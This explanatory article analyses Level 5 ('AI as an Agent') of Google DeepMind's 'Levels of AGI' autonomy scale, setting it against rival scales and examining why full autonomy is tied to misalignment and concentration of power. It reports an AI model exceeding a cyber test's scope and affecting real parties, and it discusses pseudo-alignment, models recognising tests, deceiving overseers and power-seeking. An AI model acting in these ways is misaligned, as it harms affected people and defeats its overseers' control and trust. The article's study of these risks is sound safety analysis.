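# "AI as an Agent": Level 5 of the Autonomy Scale in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

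## What does the paper mean by "AI as an Agent"?

"Levels of AGI" is a framework for rating artificial intelligence (AI) systems that eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The framework has two main scales. One rates how capable a system is, and the other describes how much independence people give a system when they use it, in six levels from 0 to 5. The top level, Autonomy Level 5, is called "AI as an Agent" and defined as "fully autonomous AI". Understanding this definition also requires the rest of its table row, one sentence in the body of the paper, and the capability scale.

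### The paper and its aim

The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, was director of human-AI interaction research at Google DeepMind when the paper came out. Her co-authors were Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Shane Legg, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Tris Warkentin. They first posted *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) on 4 November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), *Position*, is the version for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It appeared as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report an experiment. The authors revised the text again in September 2025.

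Morris (2024) wrote in *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that 100 AI experts asked to define AGI would probably give 100 related but different definitions. Researchers need shared definitions to compare models, and officials need them to write rules for those models. The paper bases its levels on those of driving automation, which run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself in every situation. Carmakers and regulators use these levels as a common shorthand.

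The borrowed numbering can be confusing because the capability, autonomy and driving scales each have a Level 5 with a different meaning.

### The capability levels

The capability scale combines depth, which is how well a system performs compared with people, and breadth, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. Narrow AI does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general AI does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

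| Capability level | Performance required | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | – | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging Narrow AI | Emerging AGI |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent Narrow AI | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
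| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional Narrow AI | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | Superhuman Narrow AI | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers. A general system has to reach the threshold on most tasks, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 to be competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, was already a Superhuman narrow system.

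The top threshold, outperforming all humans, is lower than it may sound, because a system only has to beat each person individually. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, which is a much harder standard to meet. Legg and Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the term's meaning has changed even within one laboratory.

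Two features of the capability scale matter for Autonomy Level 5. First, "Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark and leaves open which tasks a general system must master and how many, so nobody can yet run a test that certifies a system as Exceptional AGI. Second, under one of the paper's six principles for defining AGI, a system's level depends on what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A capability rating therefore doesn't cover what people allow the system to do, and the autonomy scale describes that separately.

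### The six autonomy levels

| Autonomy level | Definition | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with pencil on paper |
| 1: AI as a Tool | The human fully controls the task and uses AI to automate mundane sub-tasks | Revising a text with a grammar checker |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI takes on a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Having a language model summarise documents |
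| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI work together as equals and coordinate goals and tasks as they go | Training at chess with a chess-playing AI |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI drives the interaction; the human gives guidance and feedback or performs subtasks | Using AI to advance science, as in protein folding |
| 5: AI as an Agent | Fully autonomous AI | Autonomous personal assistants |

The examples come from very different activities, so what changes between levels is easier to see by following a single job up the scale. Suppose a sales manager receives an email inviting her to a trade fair in Lisbon.

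At Autonomy Level 1, she reads the invitation, decides to go, looks for flights with a search engine and types a reply. A grammar checker underlines a mistake in it. The software saves her a few minutes, but she starts the work, makes every decision and checks the result.

At Level 2 she pastes the correspondence into a language model and asks for a summary and possible itineraries. The model now has a substantial role, since she may never read the full correspondence. But it acts only when she asks, and she still picks the flight, checks the price and books the ticket.

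At Level 3, either side can raise an issue. The AI points out that the cheapest flight clashes with a client meeting. She replies that the meeting can move but that she wants a day in Lisbon afterwards, and the AI reworks the plan around that. Both have helped change the goal. They decide together, and each catches some of the other's mistakes.

At Level 4, the AI finds the invitation in her inbox, drafts an acceptance, plans the trip and shows her the result. She rejects the hotel, answers a question about stopovers and renews her passport, which the AI cannot do for her. The AI has started the work and made most of the choices, but she still checks them.

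At Autonomy Level 5, the AI accepts the invitation, books and pays for the trip, moves the client meeting, and finds another flight if the airline cancels the first one. She can find out about all this from her calendar, but nobody routinely reviews the steps. The AI consults her only when it recognises that a choice is hers to make, for example because the fair falls on the day of her daughter's graduation.

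The AI does hardly any more work at Autonomy Level 5 than at Level 4, but a person no longer routinely reviews the plan before it takes effect. Whether she hears about the graduation clash in time depends on the AI's judgement of what she would want to know.

### The Level 5 row

The authors set out their autonomy scale in a table with one row per level. For Autonomy Level 5 the row reads, in full:

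| Column | Entry for Autonomy Level 5 |
|---|---|
| Definition | Fully autonomous AI |
| Example systems | Autonomous AI-powered personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") |
| Unlocking capability levels | Likely: Exceptional AGI; ASI |
| Example risks introduced | Misalignment; concentration of power |

"Levels of AGI" uses "unlocking" to mean that a capability level makes an autonomy level possible or likely to succeed in use, but not necessary. Both entries in the unlocking column are general systems at the top of the capability scale. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and concentration of power means that a few people or organizations gain control over important matters. The paper gives these risks as examples, not a complete list.

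Between the second version of the paper, from January 2024, and the September 2025 revision, the only change to the row was that "Virtuoso AGI" became "Exceptional AGI", as it did throughout the text. The words "not yet unlocked" stayed, though companies released many products they called agents during those almost two years.

The table gives only part of the definition. In its main text, "Levels of AGI" adds an "implicit" condition for Autonomy Level 5, which is that the AI "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and "knows when to consult humans". A fully autonomous AI, in this sense, can still ask for help. The sales manager's assistant stays at Level 5 when it raises the graduation. It would fail the condition if it never raised such things, and it would be back at Level 4 if it asked about every booking. "Levels of AGI" counts knowing when to ask for help among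 the metacognitive abilities, which concern one's own thinking and learning.

If an AI at this level is aligned by definition, as the condition in the running text implies, it is odd for the table to list misalignment as a risk of the level. Suppose a company gives a system full control of its purchasing, and the system turns out to favour one supplier for reasons unrelated to the company's interests. Under the table, this is an AI at Autonomy Level 5 and an example of the first risk in the row, but under the running text the system was never at that level. "Levels of AGI" does not settle the matter. The two passages fit together best if the condition describes what people assume when they stop supervising a system, and the risk is that they are wrong. On that reading, Autonomy Level 5 describes an arrangement between people and a system, which can exist even when the system is misaligned.

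### Styles of interaction, or shares of control?

Scales of automation are much older than the paper. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known one in 1978, in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, and a later form appears in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard. At the lowest level, the system offers no assistance. At the next three, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. Next it acts if the user approves, and then it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. At the three levels above that, it acts first and informs the user afterwards, either always, only on request, or only if it decides this is necessary. At the highest level, it acts without human intervention.

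Each step on that list shifts a little more control from the person to the machine. Morris and colleagues call this perspective computer-centric and say that their own levels instead describe styles of interaction between a human and an AI. The difference is clearest at Autonomy Level 3, where the sales manager and the AI revise the goal together. None of Sheridan's levels has the person and the machine work out their goal together.

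The contrast is weaker near the top. "Fully autonomous AI" and a system that acts "without human intervention" are nearly the same thing, separated mainly by the clause about consulting humans. Sheridan's older scale also makes finer distinctions here. It has a level for an assistant that books the flight unless the manager objects within an hour. On the newer scale, that assistant could count as Autonomy Level 4, because the manager can still give feedback, or as Level 5, because on most days she will not.

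"Levels of AGI" supports its approach by citing the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who objects to the idea that more automation must mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and control as separate axes, so a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than operating by hand. Shneiderman blames Sheridan and Verplank's scale for spreading the single-axis view, and he finds the same fault in the levels of driving automation, which "Levels of AGI" took as its model.

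Morris and colleagues call Shneiderman's view compatible with theirs. That seems true of the general point but less true of the particular levels. Shneiderman rejects the notion of computers as teammates or collaborators, and Autonomy Level 3 is named "Collaborator". Autonomy Level 5 fits his scheme even less well. He accepts high automation with little human control for some devices, such as airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which have to act faster than a person could and whose task engineers understand well. For complex, poorly understood tasks in changing circumstances, he wants both high automation and high human control. The only example Morris and colleagues give for Autonomy Level 5 is a personal assistant, and running someone's correspondence and travel is a task of the second kind. They could answer that an AI which knows when to consult its user leaves the user in control,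 but the strength of that answer depends on how reliably the AI knows when to do so.

### A strong sense of "agent"

Companies now use "agent" in product names for almost any software in which a language model uses tools and takes several steps towards a goal someone has set. Much of that software works below autonomy Level 5. A programmer who gives a coding agent a task and reviews its changes before accepting them is using it as a consultant, or as an expert if the agent leads and the programmer mostly comments.

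Google DeepMind researchers use the word "agent" loosely too. Genewein and colleagues open their 2026 report by encouraging human readers to have their "favorite AI assistant or agent" summarise it. The 2023 table lists having a language model summarise documents as an example of Autonomy Level 2. To be an agent at Autonomy Level 5, the software would have to work without anyone invoking it or routinely checking its output, and recognise when to stop and ask.

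## Does a more capable AI have to be a more autonomous one?

According to Morris and colleagues, a more capable AI doesn't have to be a more autonomous one. Greater capability gives people more ways of working with a system, but designers and users still choose among them, weighing safety as well as performance. The right autonomy level "need not be the maximum achievable" with a given system. The sales manager could have an assistant able to run her whole trip and still use it only to summarise her correspondence.

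Capability still matters, because the higher autonomy levels are unlikely to work without it.

### What unlocks each level

For each autonomy level, Morris and colleagues name the capability levels at which they think people could, or probably would, successfully deploy and adopt AI with that much autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI as a Tool | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI |
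| 2: AI as a Consultant | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI; Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an Expert | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5: AI as an Agent | – | Exceptional AGI; ASI |

From Autonomy Level 2 upwards, each step in autonomy takes one more step in general capability, from Emerging AGI for a consultant to Exceptional AGI for an agent. Expert Narrow AI makes collaboration likely, but even Exceptional Narrow AI makes Autonomy Level 4 only possible, and no narrow system is listed for Autonomy Level 5. Superhuman Narrow AI, the paper's rating for AlphaFold, is not listed in these columns.

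Autonomy Level 5 is also the only level involving AI that has no "possible" entry. Expert AGI, one capability level down, would be the obvious candidate, but "Levels of AGI" gives no reason for omitting it. The reason may be that mistakes would do too much harm when nobody reviews the work.

The entries are predictions from 2023 and aren't based on experiments. They also concern adoption, which depends on law and public trust as well as skill. A system's absence from a row therefore doesn't mean it could never work at that level.

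### Uneven skills and knowing when to ask

A narrow system generally needs a higher performance rating than a general one to unlock the same autonomy level. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the uneven skills of general systems. An Emerging AGI is probably Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those tasks. A narrow system has no stronger skills elsewhere for people to draw on.

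If that is right, an autonomy level belongs to a system doing a particular task, not to the system as a whole. The sales manager might let her assistant book flights unsupervised but check every contract it drafts. "Levels of AGI" allows for this, saying that people may deploy one AGI at different autonomy levels in different circumstances. But this makes the missing "possible" entry harder to defend, because an Expert AGI that was exceptional at booking travel could presumably work at Autonomy Level 5 on that task.

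The paper's other reason is that Autonomy Levels 3 to 5 "may only work well" if the AI also has strong metacognitive abilities, including learning when to ask for help, modelling what other people think, and social and emotional skills. For example, a collaborator has to notice that its partner has misunderstood the plan, and an agent has to notice that a decision isn't its own to make. This could explain why narrow systems gradually disappear from the table as autonomy increases. It fits the paper's own examples less well, because a chess program illustrates Level 3 and protein-folding AI illustrates Level 4, and neither needs social skills to be useful.

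### An AGI that is not an agent

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Taken literally, this definition excludes any system that works only under close supervision, however capable it is. Morris and colleagues judge AGI by potential instead of deployment, because a deployment test would introduce legal, social, ethical and safety hurdles unrelated to the technology. Under such a test, a company that withheld a very capable system because it seemed dangerous would not count as having built AGI.

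An Exceptional AGI could be used only to answer questions. "Levels of AGI" matches the AGI threshold in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, the same capability level that makes Autonomy Level 5 likely. It criticizes the charter's focus on economic value but not the words "highly autonomous".

A system can also perform below its capability rating because of how people use it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert Narrow AI but think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users struggle to write good prompts.

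### The self-driving car

Cars are a test case because engineers have been building autonomous ones for years. SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of driving automation in its standard *J3016* (2021). At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as one city centre, and can bring the car to a safe stop without a person's help. Level 5 removes those limits. The standard doesn't count choosing the destination or departure time as driving at any level.

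Morris and colleagues expect that people will still have reasons to use a car with no automation even when cars with Level 5 driving automation are widely available. Driving lessons and driving tests require one, some people enjoy driving, and sensors may be unreliable after a breakdown or in extreme weather. All of these reasons except unreliable sensors come from people needing or wanting to drive themselves, rather than from the car's limits.

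The same passage raises a problem for the table. The paper rates a car with Level 5 driving automation as probably Superhuman Narrow AI. It adds that Exceptional performance might be enough technically, but the public may not accept such cars as safe until they outperform every human driver. In the table, however, Exceptional Narrow AI unlocks at most AI as an Expert, and Superhuman Narrow AI unlocks nothing, so the row for "fully autonomous AI" leaves out the most familiar example of a fully autonomous machine.

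Metacognition may not explain this, because driverless cars, which are narrow systems, can already detect to some extent when to consult people. SAE International calls it "remote assistance" when a person elsewhere advises a car that has met a situation it cannot manage. The car still does all the driving. In one example from SAE's standard, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

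Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, works this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its human assistants answer requests from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously, and a car can reject the advice. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. With so few assistants, the cars have to handle most situations alone and identify the ones they can't.

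AI systems don't always judge well when to ask a person for help, and a request that makes sense for one car can be a mistake when hundreds of cars make it at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and after the power cut it began giving the cars more information about outages so they could act more decisively.

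A car's driving level may even depend on what it does while it waits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably fits better at Level 3, which relies on a person to take over. A car may also fail to ask for help when it should. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident that exposed the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help.

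So a narrow system can have a limited ability to know when to ask for help. The car needs help with obstacles and signals, but it never has to work out whether its passenger would rather attend a graduation than a trade fair. Metacognition is a good reason to expect that an AI running someone's correspondence will have to be general, but it gives little reason to deny that a car can be fully autonomous at driving. The table looks incomplete on this point. If "fully autonomous" can mean autonomous within one task, adding Superhuman Narrow AI as a "possible" entry would fix it.

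*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. It gives a Waymo car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with tools, gets 3 for both. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they show how a less general system can be more autonomous.

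"Levels of AGI" comes from Google DeepMind, where Gabriel also works, but the two papers connect full autonomy with capability in nearly opposite ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is robustly aligned, its effects are contained and its capabilities are significantly limited. Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to succeed only with the most capable systems. These positions are compatible because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are judging when full autonomy is desirable, while Morris and colleagues are predicting when it will work. Together, they imply that people should be most cautious about giving full autonomy to the systems most likely to succeed with it.

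### Autonomy as a design decision

A rival scale separates autonomy from capability more sharply. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. To show that developers can choose this freely, they imagine an agent that is asked to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and they change only the user's role while keeping the model, tools and request the same.

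| User's role | How the work proceeds | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2: Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work; the user can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| 3: Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
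| 4: Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action | Devin |
| 5: Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity logs and switch it off | The AI Scientist |

These names describe the user, unlike those on the Google DeepMind scale, which describe the AI. A "consultant" here is a person the agent consults.

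At the observer level, the user's only means of involvement is an emergency off-switch. If the agent hits an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. They think one could be justified if developers can show that human intervention makes the result worse, for example because the material is too complex for the user to follow, or if the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world.

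*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) already uses the scale to assess risk. It places every observer-level agent in the highest of its three risk tiers, whatever the agent's other scores. Even an observer-level agent confined to a simulation would be in that tier.

Feng and colleagues also outline a test called an assisted evaluation, which measures the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen threshold on a set of tasks. The agent first works alone, and if it passes, it is rated at the observer level. If it fails, a standby user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then also offers advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. To save money, testers can start at the level they expect and move up or down.

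Suppose the threshold is a score of 80%. An agent scores 60% alone, 75% with approvals and 85% once the user also answers its questions, so it rates as Level 3 on this scale, with the user as consultant. Its developers then swap in a better model and change nothing else, including the user's role. The agent now scores 82% alone, so it rates as observer level. The test therefore measures capability and design together, which is awkward for a theory that separates them. The observer level also requires that the agent have no channel for user input, and passing without help doesn't show this. The result is more useful as a warning of how independently an agent could work if people let it. That would suit the paper's proposed "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate.

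### How far do the two views disagree?

Feng and colleagues write that powerful capabilities support effective agents at every autonomy level, "not just the higher ones, as suggested by prior frameworks". They cite two works for the prior frameworks, including "Levels of AGI", and also acknowledge borrowing from its human-centred approach.

This criticism is hard to sustain against the paper's text. Morris and colleagues say that lower autonomy levels may remain desirable for particular tasks and contexts as AI approaches and passes AGI, and they stress the value of using no AI at all. The criticism has more force against the table, which lists the most capable systems beside the highest autonomy level. A hurried reader could easily think that such systems belong at that level.

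Researchers disagree about how autonomous a weak system can be. Feng and colleagues hold that an agent of modest ability can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Suppose a website lets a toxicity detector delete comments without a moderator. Morris and colleagues rate such detectors as Competent Narrow AI, which in their unlocking table makes nothing higher than a consultant possible, and a consultant acts only when a person invokes it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the detector is highly autonomous because the website set it up that way. That scale describes what the developers chose, while the unlocking table predicts which choices will turn out well, so the website's choice may still turn out badly.

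The two scales differ most at the top. When the sales manager's assistant at Autonomy Level 5 finds that the trade fair falls on her daughter's graduation, it asks her what to do. That makes it closer to the rival scale's approver level, one below the top level, observer. An observer-level assistant would choose between the two events itself. She could read its decision in a log, but her only way to stop it would be to switch the assistant off, and then it couldn't rebook her cancelled flight. An observer-level agent couldn't meet the paper's condition for Autonomy Level 5, because even if it could identify when to consult a human, it would have no way to receive the answer.

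## Why does the paper link full autonomy to misalignment and concentration of power?

Morris and colleagues never explain the link. They list both risks in a table column headed "Example Risks Introduced", where the other rows are just as brief, and they don't argue in the main text that full autonomy leads to either one.

| Autonomy level | Example risks |
|---|---|
| 1: AI as a Tool | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
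| 2: AI as a Consultant | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Treating AI as human, as in one-sided emotional relationships; rapid societal change |
| 4: AI as an Expert | Society-wide ennui; mass labour displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: AI as an Agent | Misalignment; concentration of power |

In the main text, Morris and colleagues say a little more about misalignment and concentration of power, but they connect both with capability rather than autonomy. They expect extreme risks to emerge mostly at Exceptional AGI and ASI. They suggest that an AI that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a mis-specified goal, one that fails to capture what its designers wanted. An earlier passage gives the example of a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI is given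 $100,000 and several months to make $1 million. Morris and colleagues object that aiming only at profit could introduce alignment risks. For instance, an AI could meet the target through fraud.

"Levels of AGI" discusses concentration of power only among countries. The first nation to reach ASI might gain a large geopolitical or military advantage, and international relations could become unstable if AI advances faster than diplomacy. This discussion doesn't cover companies or a government's power over its own citizens.

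### What autonomy adds to capability

Suppose the sales manager's AI is an Exceptional AGI that secretly favours one airline. At Autonomy Level 2, she asks it for itineraries, it leaves out the cheaper flights, and she books an expensive one herself. So a misaligned AI can do harm with very little autonomy if people rely on what it tells them. At Autonomy Level 5, the same AI also pays for every flight. She has no routine reason to compare prices, so the favouritism can go on for years.

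At Autonomy Level 4, a person reviews the AI's plan, and at Level 5 she no longer does. How much protection this removes depends on how good a reviewer she was. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that it is difficult to supervise a system more capable than its overseer, and that this gets harder as the gap between them grows. A person reviewing an Exceptional AGI's work at Autonomy Level 4 might approve a plan whose flaws she cannot see.

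The risk of misalignment therefore comes partly from the capability that Autonomy Level 5 requires. It would also make sense in the row for Autonomy Level 4 if an Exceptional AGI were doing the work.

### Can an aligned agent be misaligned?

The paper by Shah and colleagues is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity, and it focuses on preparing for Exceptional AGI. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote "Levels of AGI", are among its authors. The paper sorts the ways AI can cause harm into four areas.

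| Risk area | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | Giving answers that convince human overseers, although the AI knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | Overloading a power line that, unknown to the AI, needs maintenance |
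| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented it | – |

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a bias that the AI follows by instinct and a harmful act that training has led it to regard as good.

The distinction between misalignment and mistakes matters for an agent that has to know when to consult people. The sales manager's assistant has made a mistake if it books the trade fair over her daughter's graduation because it failed to work out that the day mattered, but it is misaligned if it knew she would object and kept quiet to get the trip booked. Morris and colleagues list only misalignment, probably because they expect incorrect task execution to be less of a problem by Expert AGI. Shah and colleagues likewise name greater capability as one remedy for mistakes. Greater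 capability does not fix misalignment, because a more capable system can also hide its aims better.

It is still unclear why misalignment is listed as a risk of a level defined by aligned behaviour. One possible explanation is that the level is an ideal that real systems may fall short of. The entry "not yet unlocked" seems to support this reading, because people could already leave software agents running unsupervised by the September 2025 revision. If removing supervision were enough, the level would have been reached. On this reading, a misaligned system never reaches the level, so misalignment is a risk of trying to reach it. The scale would then have no level for a dangerous unsupervised agent, which is the kind regulators would most want to classify.

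Alignment could instead be only what people assume when they stop checking. That reading explains why the risk is new at Autonomy Level 5. It also fits "not yet unlocked", because a company can give an agent full autonomy too early and fail. The wording counts against this reading, because it describes what the AI can do, not what people believe about it. Even so, this reading makes better sense of the row as a whole.

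The same puzzle recurs in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Google DeepMind's levels. The survey calls its Level 5 "Value-Aligned Agent" and gives the main threat at that level as pseudo-alignment, in which outwardly cooperative behaviour conceals misalignment. An observer would call a pseudo-aligned agent value-aligned even though it isn't. Feng and colleagues' scale avoids this problem because its levels don't describe an agent's values.

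### Checking before the checks stop

People need good evidence that an AI is aligned before they stop supervising it. Shah and colleagues don't count on having enough. Their first line of defence is to train an aligned model. Their second is to limit the damage if that fails, by treating the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. AI systems would do part of the monitoring, so an agent could be watched without continuous human oversight, but people would then have to trust the monitors as well.

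Recent tests support this caution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to cyber tasks in its general-release models were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But an agent fit for Autonomy Level 5 would have to recognise the limits of its task and either stay within them or ask.

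People also disagree about what to call such behaviour. In a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin faults Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that it could have handled the matter better. Both explanations can be true, because a configuration error can give an agent access it should not have, and the agent's alignment affects what it does with that access.

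After a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers still have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmark scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

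The most detailed public attempt at such a measurement is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It assesses misalignment that testers know about separately from misalignment they have missed. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that testers have missed. It bases this on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment of the current ones. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could weaken several of the four lines at once, because the record of earlier models also depends on tests. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

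METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

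Limited capability will no longer protect people at Autonomy Level 5, which Morris and colleagues expect to succeed only with Exceptional AGI or ASI. The case for ending supervision would then have to rest on safeguards and evidence about alignment, which METR found less convincing than limited capability.

### How full autonomy could concentrate power

Morris and colleagues don't explain how full autonomy could lead to concentration of power, but we can infer a possible mechanism from the fact that rulers and company heads usually need other people's cooperation. A government that wants to stop paying pensions to its critics needs officials to draw up the list, programmers to change the payment system and managers to sign it off. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell a newspaper, which limits what a government can order.

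An AI consultant helps officials work faster without replacing them. At Autonomy Level 4, one AI might do most of the work, but someone still sees the plan and can object. At Autonomy Level 5, no one routinely sees the plan, so the few people who control the AI could give an order and the AI could carry it out before anyone else knew. On this account, an AI that is capable enough can replace the officials, but it takes full autonomy to remove the last person who could refuse to carry out the plan.

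Power could also concentrate slowly, without anyone planning it. Companies that replace staff with AI to keep up with competitors may each be acting reasonably, but together they weaken workers' bargaining position. A state that draws most of its revenue from automated companies depends less on its citizens, so its leaders have less reason to listen to them.

This slower process is a structural risk as Shah and colleagues use the term. They leave structural risks out of their plan because dealing with them often requires new norms or institutions. A sudden seizure of power is harder to classify. If a customer used an AI for it against the developer's wishes, it would be misuse. If the developer's own leaders did it, the AI would be following the developer's intent, so it would be neither misuse nor misalignment. It might not be a structural risk either, since one person could have prevented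 it by choosing differently. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas don't cover everything, and this seems to be one of the gaps.

One objection to this mechanism is that the capability scale covers only non-physical tasks, so an Exceptional AGI could replace clerks and analysts but could not by itself replace police officers or soldiers. Until robots can do that work, a ruler still needs people who might disobey. Another objection is that power might spread instead of concentrating if many rival groups had agents of similar ability, though many agents already run on models from a few companies.

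Developers could train an AI to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious official would, but whoever controls the model can usually retrain it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites research in which small amounts of further training overwrote the behaviour that safety training had instilled.

### Does reducing one risk increase the other?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung focus mainly on a conflict between the two risks. As a first approximation, they call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They define AGI as a system better than humans at virtually every cognitive task, which is closer to ASI than to Exceptional AGI.

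If such a system is misaligned, it might try to take power from humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. Critics reply that extreme amounts of power may be no more useful than moderate amounts, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that these drawbacks could be small for a system far superior to humans, and that more power keeps helping with some goals, such as maximising pleasure. Another objection is that AI may act on a jumble of habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that any system deserving the name AGI could plan, and would therefore notice that power is useful. They think a system of habits, or one with limited goals, might be less dangerous. They present the whole argument as credible but not established.

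If the system is aligned instead, it does what its controllers want, and they may want to dominate everyone else. A misaligned AI would be of little use to them, since they couldn't rely on it to carry out a long plan.

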